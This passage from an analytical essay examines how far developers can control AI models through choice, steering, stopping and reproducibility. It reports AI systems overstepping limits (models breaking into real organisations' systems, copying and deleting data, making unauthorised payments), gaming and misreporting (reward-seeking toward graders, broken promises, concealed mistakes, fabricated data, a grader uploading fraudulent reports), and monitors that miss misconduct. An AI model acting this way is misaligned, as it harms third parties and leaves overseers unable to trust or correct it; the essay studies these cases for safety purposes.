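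The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the "teacher", the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, the trait disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers, but not when the researchers removed the prompts. The remaining examples may still have carried the trait, and the new answers may have counteracted it. Engels and Nanda discuss seven hypotheses for why filtering fails, and say they still do not know which examples, or which of their characteristics, pass the traits on.

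They nevertheless found, by experimenting on the training process, that they could remove two of the traits by changing the teacher. They could therefore partly steer the model without an explanation, but only for traits they had already noticed.

### Models that learn to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. Observing the model in training therefore cannot distinguish the two, just as barometer readings cannot show whether the needle causes storms if nobody has ever moved it by hand.

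Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, solved this problem with an intervention. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy read the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it read that the grader prefers, what it read about the grader must be influencing it. Describing only the grader would have left the result ambiguous, because a model might infer that users want the same thing.

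The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader.

The researchers then examined four stages of a training run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On trivial matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

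Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. According to the documents, the grader and the leadership wanted opposite things.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, if the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, if the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
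| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

To compare such differences fairly, the researchers use odds, R / (1 − R), where R is the rate of the behaviour. The documents that favoured finishing the task made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high as the other documents did at the early stage, and about 68 times as high at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

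The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who saw only those results would have judged it trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues considered several alternative explanations for the change, including that later versions were better at absorbing the documents, and found none of them adequate. The released o3 may behave differently, because the versions tested had no safety training.

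OpenAI chose the rewards in this run but had less control over their effects, because the training that improved the model's scores also strengthened a tendency that OpenAI did not want. Examining a model's internals could help reveal such a tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

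### Forecasting what training will do

Developers can forecast some effects of reinforcement learning without explaining individual answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics and treats behaviours as competing variants. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and those attempts score better than comparable ones by an average advantage Ā, one batch of training strengthens it by

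Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Suppose that a way of cheating has an advantage of 2 and occurs in one attempt in 1,000. The push towards it is 0.002κη. Once it occurs in one attempt in ten, the push is 0.2κη, a hundred times stronger, if the advantage stays the same. A behaviour can therefore look negligible early in training and spread quickly later.

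The developers of the Beam model fitted the constant to a single run and used it to predict how much different parts of the reward would rise. They report that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning is informative but can change greatly during training, so predictions improve when they also account for the behaviour's advantage. The reward rises in proportion to how much the scores of comparable attempts still differ, so when all attempts at a problem earn the same score, training can no longer favour some over others.

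Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of one such trait, reward-seeking, which means acting on what the model believes the grader rewards. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes this trait more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking could prevail even from a very low starting probability if the training was varied enough. The boundary between where it prevailed and where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a log-log graph, so multiplying the variety by a fixed factor could offset each tenfold reduction in the starting probability.

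If this is right, developers face an awkward choice about how varied to make training. Varied data helped networks trained on Othello games and Manhattan routes learn how their environments work, but in reinforcement learning, variety may also teach a model how its grader works. Forecasts of this kind improve steering, but only after someone has named a behaviour and measured how often it occurs.

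### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

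Nobody had established the cause at that point, and on May 2 OpenAI still offered only an "early assessment". The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

In an invented example, the total reward is a weighted average of two signals, and the model can give either a frank or a flattering answer.

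| Weight of user ratings | Frank answer (main signal 0.9, users 0.5) | Flattering answer (main signal 0.6, users 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If two changes each add 25 percentage points to the weight of user ratings, neither would lead training to reward flattery on its own, but the two together would. A team that tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

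OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and no evaluation measured it before release. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version first.

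In this case, OpenAI kept control over choice and stopping but not over steering. It could stop the model without explaining its behaviour because it still had the old version and because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls. It also helped that the fault was easy to see and that the service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A better understanding of how reward signals interact might have prevented the problem, but so might a simple test for flattery, which requires no explanation of the model.

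Neither of OpenAI's remedies works for a model with public parameters, because other people run their own copies with their own system prompts. The Marketing AI Institute quotes Roetzer on the GPT-4o episode: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

A company may also hesitate to stop a model that its own staff depend on. But an OpenAI employee quoted in the newsletter thezvi said that the company had taken down a popular internal system for further testing, even though this slowed its own work.

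### Claude models that entered real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed.

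All four happened in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote or did about the evidence that the systems were real |
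|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 systems installed it | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Wrote that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Stopped after it concluded that the systems were real |
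| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently attacked real targets that they believed were simulated. In a September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

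Experiments support the new account. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the original evidence without the preceding record, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Similar experiments weakened the one reassuring case, because the internal research model continued its attack in most reruns.

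Premise B2, that people choose whether and where to deploy a model, is only partly true of these incidents. Anthropic chose to run the exercises, but nobody chose to run them on the open internet. Steering also failed, because the company's pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct this severe. The ability to stop a model didn't help much either. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered what had happened only when it searched the records later.

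Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the partner's test environments had been isolated as intended, and isolating a model does not require explaining it. But isolation would not have been an option in a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Preventing them would have required a better forecast of the model's behaviour or tighter limits on what it could do.

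Attempts to explain the behaviour have had limited success so far. Studies of Mythos 5's activations gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic searched the model's training for what caused the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and additional training on good conduct reduced it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Developers had therefore improved the behaviour without finding its cause, although Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to real systems.

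The company has since added tests for these behaviours, strengthened its monitoring and test environments, and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without safeguards. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### OpenAI's published cases

The July disclosure concerned agents that had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, outside researchers documented another case, in which OpenAI's agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about programming, starting in mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks and said it had chosen not to publish the case because it resembled those it had already shared.

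On September 16 OpenAI published six more reports of AI misbehavior and promised to disclose such incidents systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. By mid-October there were 19 reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the incidents had happened in May or June.

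In one case, which OpenAI rated as critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, on June 26, a model made a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet that did not belong to the testers. OpenAI discovered this in September.

In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about its actions, in one case about whether they were ethical and in the other about whether it had permission. Anyone reading this reasoning at the time could have noticed the problem without a deeper explanation of the model. This evidence may become less useful, however. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

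The hospital case also shows a weakness in the rewards. An automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that something similar lay behind the Hugging Face breach. If a grader overlooks successful cheating and rewards the response, it gives the cheating a positive advantage in the Beam equation, and training makes the cheating more likely.

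OpenAI chose these tasks and graders, but it did not foresee what its models would do, and it often learned of the misconduct too late to stop it. It has responded by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its graders, and monitoring all this activity for misconduct.

Such reports don't show how common these failures are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That ratio reflects what the companies publish and is weak evidence of whose models behave worse.

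### How well reviewers catch errors

People who cannot foresee what a model will do may still be able to check its work. Inside OpenAI, a monitor that uses GPT-5.4 reviews tens of millions of records of coding agents and flags misconduct within 30 minutes. According to AI News, it found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others they had missed. But the employees were reporting problems they happened to notice, so this comparison does not measure how well people do when checking is their job. It also leaves out any incidents that both the employees and the monitor missed.

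Even careful human reviewers are limited by the number of records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. At one minute each, reading them all would take roughly 4,000 people a full working year. A random sample of a million records would probably have missed all four incidents. They consisted of seven runs, so if each run is one record, the sample would have had only about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic used an automatic scan to select 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

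People can still notice things that automated tests miss. The expert testers of GPT-4o sensed a problem even though the evaluations and user trials looked good. But their impression was vague, and the company had no rule that gave it enough weight to delay the release.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes. On October 6, one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. When Anthropic later tested several monitors on its own incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. The developers of the successful monitors already knew what to look for, so these tests do not show how many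 unfamiliar kinds of misconduct the monitors would catch.

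## What reproducibility adds to control

Premise B3 of argument B is that people can repeat both the training and the deployment of a model. Whether this is true, and how much it helps, depends on what they want to get again. "Reproducibility" can mean getting

- the same output from the same model and input;
- the same model from a second training run;
- the same behaviour from training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a computer's random choices;
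- the same scientific finding when other people study the question.

A model's outputs can be reproducible even when people misunderstand how it produces them. One horse classifier relied on a source tag in the photographs. It could give the same answer to the same photograph every time, but anyone who concluded from its test scores that it recognised horses would have been wrong.

### Why the same question can get different answers

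Computers round the numbers inside a model, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, 100.4 rounds to 100 twice. In the second, the small numbers are added together first, so the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model adds up long lists of numbers for every word it produces.

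Chatbots usually choose each word or word fragment at random, according to the model's probabilities. At "temperature zero" the software always takes the most probable one, so the output should never vary, but in practice it does. A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) disputes this explanation, since multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

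He traces the variation to the way servers group requests into batches. The software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A user's answer can therefore change with the number of other users, regardless of what they ask.

To measure the effect, Horace He gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 words or word fragments. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When he used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

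This fix slows the model down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Little effort had gone into optimising the fix, so the slowdown may shrink.

Getting the same answer on a different machine is harder. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of GPUs can also change a model's answers, especially if it reasons at length, because a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that made the results of the linear layers, a major part of the calculation, identical to the last bit on three types of GPU. Image generators have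 a similar problem. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), their output can depend on the batch even when the user fixes the seed.

Exact repetition can help developers control training as well as test results. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its parameters. If the programs round numbers differently, the model in effect learns from the answers of a slightly different model. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the programs matched exactly, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

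### Repeating a training run

A seed fixes a network's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used software library. With the right settings, developers can repeat a training run on the same platform and software version, but PyTorch does not generally guarantee identical results if the type of GPU or the software version changes. The paper also cites researchers who exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models by recording and replaying the random choices.

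Training can magnify small numerical differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting parameters led to a very different final model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that repeating a language model's initial training with the same seed produced models that behaved only slightly more alike than models trained with different seeds.

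For a large language model, the cost of another run is also an obstacle. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models that outsiders could try to retrain, because its developers published the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the version with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is

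56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

The 56 days included restarts after crashes. The team also ran the later stages several times with different settings, so anyone reproducing the model would have to make the same choices too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another release of this kind, with saved versions from every major stage. Many other "open" models come with their parameters but not their training data, so outsiders can run them but cannot repeat their training.

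Developers seldom need to retrain a model to restore it, because they can save a copy, as OpenAI did with the earlier version of GPT-4o. The ability to stop a model therefore depends more on careful storage than on repeatable training.

### Models that differ only in their seed

A model retrained with a new seed may behave differently from the old one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training conditions. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these models, so the one a developer gets depends on arbitrary details of training.

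One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate but not β and D separately. With either pair of values below, the same equations would fit the same early data, but the two pairs give very different peaks.

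| β | D | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per day | 10 days | 0.2 per day | 30% |
| 0.7 per day | 2 days | 0.2 per day | 5% |

D'Amour and colleagues showed that the starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast of an epidemic, though few people would think of choosing that value as a decision about its size.

They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on altered ones, so choosing the network that scored best on the usual test would not have yielded the most robust one.

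Performance also varied among ten networks that the researchers trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. It varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly for the fifth. The test with the new camera used only 287 images, though the difference in variation was statistically significant.

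A seed can also affect which shortcuts a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, using five initial training runs and 20 fine-tuning runs from each. All did about equally well on the standard test, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes, for example rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Across occupations, the correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

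These failures differ from the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, which several kinds of model learned because it improved prediction. In the sentence task, the data were consistent with models that had strong stereotypes and models that had weak ones, and the seed helped determine which kind training produced. People had chosen the data, the objective and the type of network, as premise B2 requires, but those choices did not determine how the model would behave.

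Developers can use this variation by training several models, testing them under the conditions that matter and keeping the best. This gives them some control over the model's behaviour without having to explain it. It works only for behaviour they think to test, and only if one of the models behaves well.

#### Repeated training of language models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers were less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

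κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a value of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to 62.5% of them. Two of the ten runs at the largest size did unusually well or badly on the tests, and in both the training error had suddenly spiked.

Larger models can also be inconsistent. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly in accuracy on several benchmarks, even when the researchers kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the starting parameters.

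Variation between training runs can reverse the apparent effect of a training method. Some researchers first train a language model on an artificial language in the hope that it will then learn human languages faster. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in models with 154 million parameters, the same set-up sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another. But *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that the overall effect was consistent in direction and size across three random seeds in a model with 3 billion parameters. The two studies differ in more than model size, so they do not show that larger models are generally more stable.

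### Findings that other people can check

Repeating a calculation exactly can reproduce a wrong answer. A common cause of such errors is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares it to giving away the answers before an exam. Suppose researchers have two X-rays of every patient and divide the images at random into training and test sets. The model may then score well by recognising patients it has already seen. Anyone who runs the same code on the same data will get the same inflated score, but the model will do worse on new patients.

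In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They distinguish eight types, from textbook errors to problems that researchers do not yet know how to solve. They also re-examined studies that predict civil wars, where many researchers believed complex models were far better than logistic regression, a much older method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

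Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list last updated in May 2024, covers 648 affected papers in 30 fields, more than double the earlier count. The list includes only errors that someone has looked for and found, so it does not show what share of all papers has the problem. Leakage weakens control because people may deploy a model believing it is more accurate than it is.

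Repeating a study on other models can show how far its finding extends. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) repeated the experiment in which training on insecure code made chatbots broadly harmful. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. The difference between seeds may partly be noise. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between training on insecure and on secure code was 1.0 point with one seed and 2.1 with the other, and only the larger gap was statistically significant.

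Researchers could repeat the GPT-4o experiment because OpenAI still let customers fine-tune a version from August 2024. When a company retires a model without having released its parameters, outsiders can no longer run it to check earlier findings, and a newer model with a similar name is not the same model. Releasing the parameters solves this problem because people can keep their own copies, but those copies also make the model harder to stop.

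### Determinism without foresight

A system is deterministic if the same starting conditions always lead to the same result. This does not make it predictable. Take a number x between 0 and 1, and repeatedly replace it according to the rule

x ← 4x(1 − x)

Ten steps lead to about 0.04 from a starting value of 0.300, and to about 0.62 from 0.301. Anyone can repeat either calculation and get the same answer, but knowing the first result doesn't help to predict the second.

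Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether neural network training is sensitive in a similar way. They trained a network for a while, made a copy, slightly changed the copy and trained both to the end with all randomness fixed. Any later difference had to come from that one change. To compare the final parameters θ and θ′, they mixed them in different proportions α and measured how much the loss L rose:

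barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

If the barrier is high, mixtures of the two networks work much worse than the networks themselves, which means training has led to separate solutions. Changing a single parameter reliably caused this early in training, but not later.

The comparison with a butterfly is limited because small differences grow exponentially in many chaotic systems, but the distance between these networks did not. Networks that had already gone through a long first stage of training were far more stable than new ones, though extending that stage sometimes made language models less stable. A barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently, because one can reorder a network's internal units without changing its outputs. Studies like that of D'Amour and colleagues provide the evidence that such differences matter in use.

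A deterministic model can surprise people even if it is not sensitive to small changes. For example, randomness did not cause the classifier to label a Ferrari as a horse.

Repeatability lets people predict what a deterministic model will do when they know exactly what input it will receive, because they can run a copy first. A bank could check how its model will score every current customer, for example. But nobody can list all the questions that users will ask a chatbot, and an agent's later inputs depend on how the world responds to its earlier actions. To predict what a model will do with an untried input, people need either an explanation or evidence from similar cases.

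### Experiments on models

Repeatability helps people find out why a model did something. They can run it again with one part of the input changed and everything else the same. If the output changes, that part caused the change.

Researchers can rerun a model with one change while holding fixed the other factors that affect its output, such as the seed and the batch size. They can therefore answer a counterfactual question about a particular output, such as whether it would have been different without the change. No medical trial can do this for an individual patient, because nobody can treat the same patient again under the same conditions. If researchers cannot repeat a run exactly, they can still run the model many times with and without the change and compare how often it behaves in a certain way. That answers a question about interventions, the second level of Pearl's ladder. The same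 reasoning applies when the change is an edit to the network's internal activations.

Another reason training experiments need repeated runs is that changing only the seed can change the result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes researchers who had been comparing single runs of different training methods. They then repeated one method with only the seed changed, which gave them "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". The variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

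The pixelated photographs show how much this can matter. If accuracy has a standard deviation σ between runs, and researchers train n networks with each of two methods, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/n)

With σ = 2.4 points and one network per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 3.4 points, so a three-point improvement could easily be luck. With ten networks per method, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the same improvement would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

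Repeated training runs can also show that a cause operates in more than one model. At one stage of training, small language models did worse than chance on a task in which a name appears twice. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a test on nine training runs that differed in their seed, starting parameters or data order. Replacing the second appearance of the name with a different name moved the models towards the right answer in all nine runs, so the repeated name was a cause of the mistake in each of them.

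Researchers can find out when a behaviour begins by testing versions of a model saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with the open models that had become harmful. By the last saved version that showed no statistically significant wider effect, the models had learned, on average, 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. Developers could therefore often avoid the wider effect by stopping training earlier, although a small effect might already be present. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers made each training step much smaller instead. This removed about three quarters of the harmful effect and kept nearly all of the skill.

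These experiments improve steering, but cost limits them. Ten full training runs of a model like Olmo 3 would cost about $27.5 million, so researchers usually repeat the training of much smaller models and hope the results carry over to larger ones. Sometimes they do not; among the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only those with more than 200 billion parameters became harmful with both seeds.
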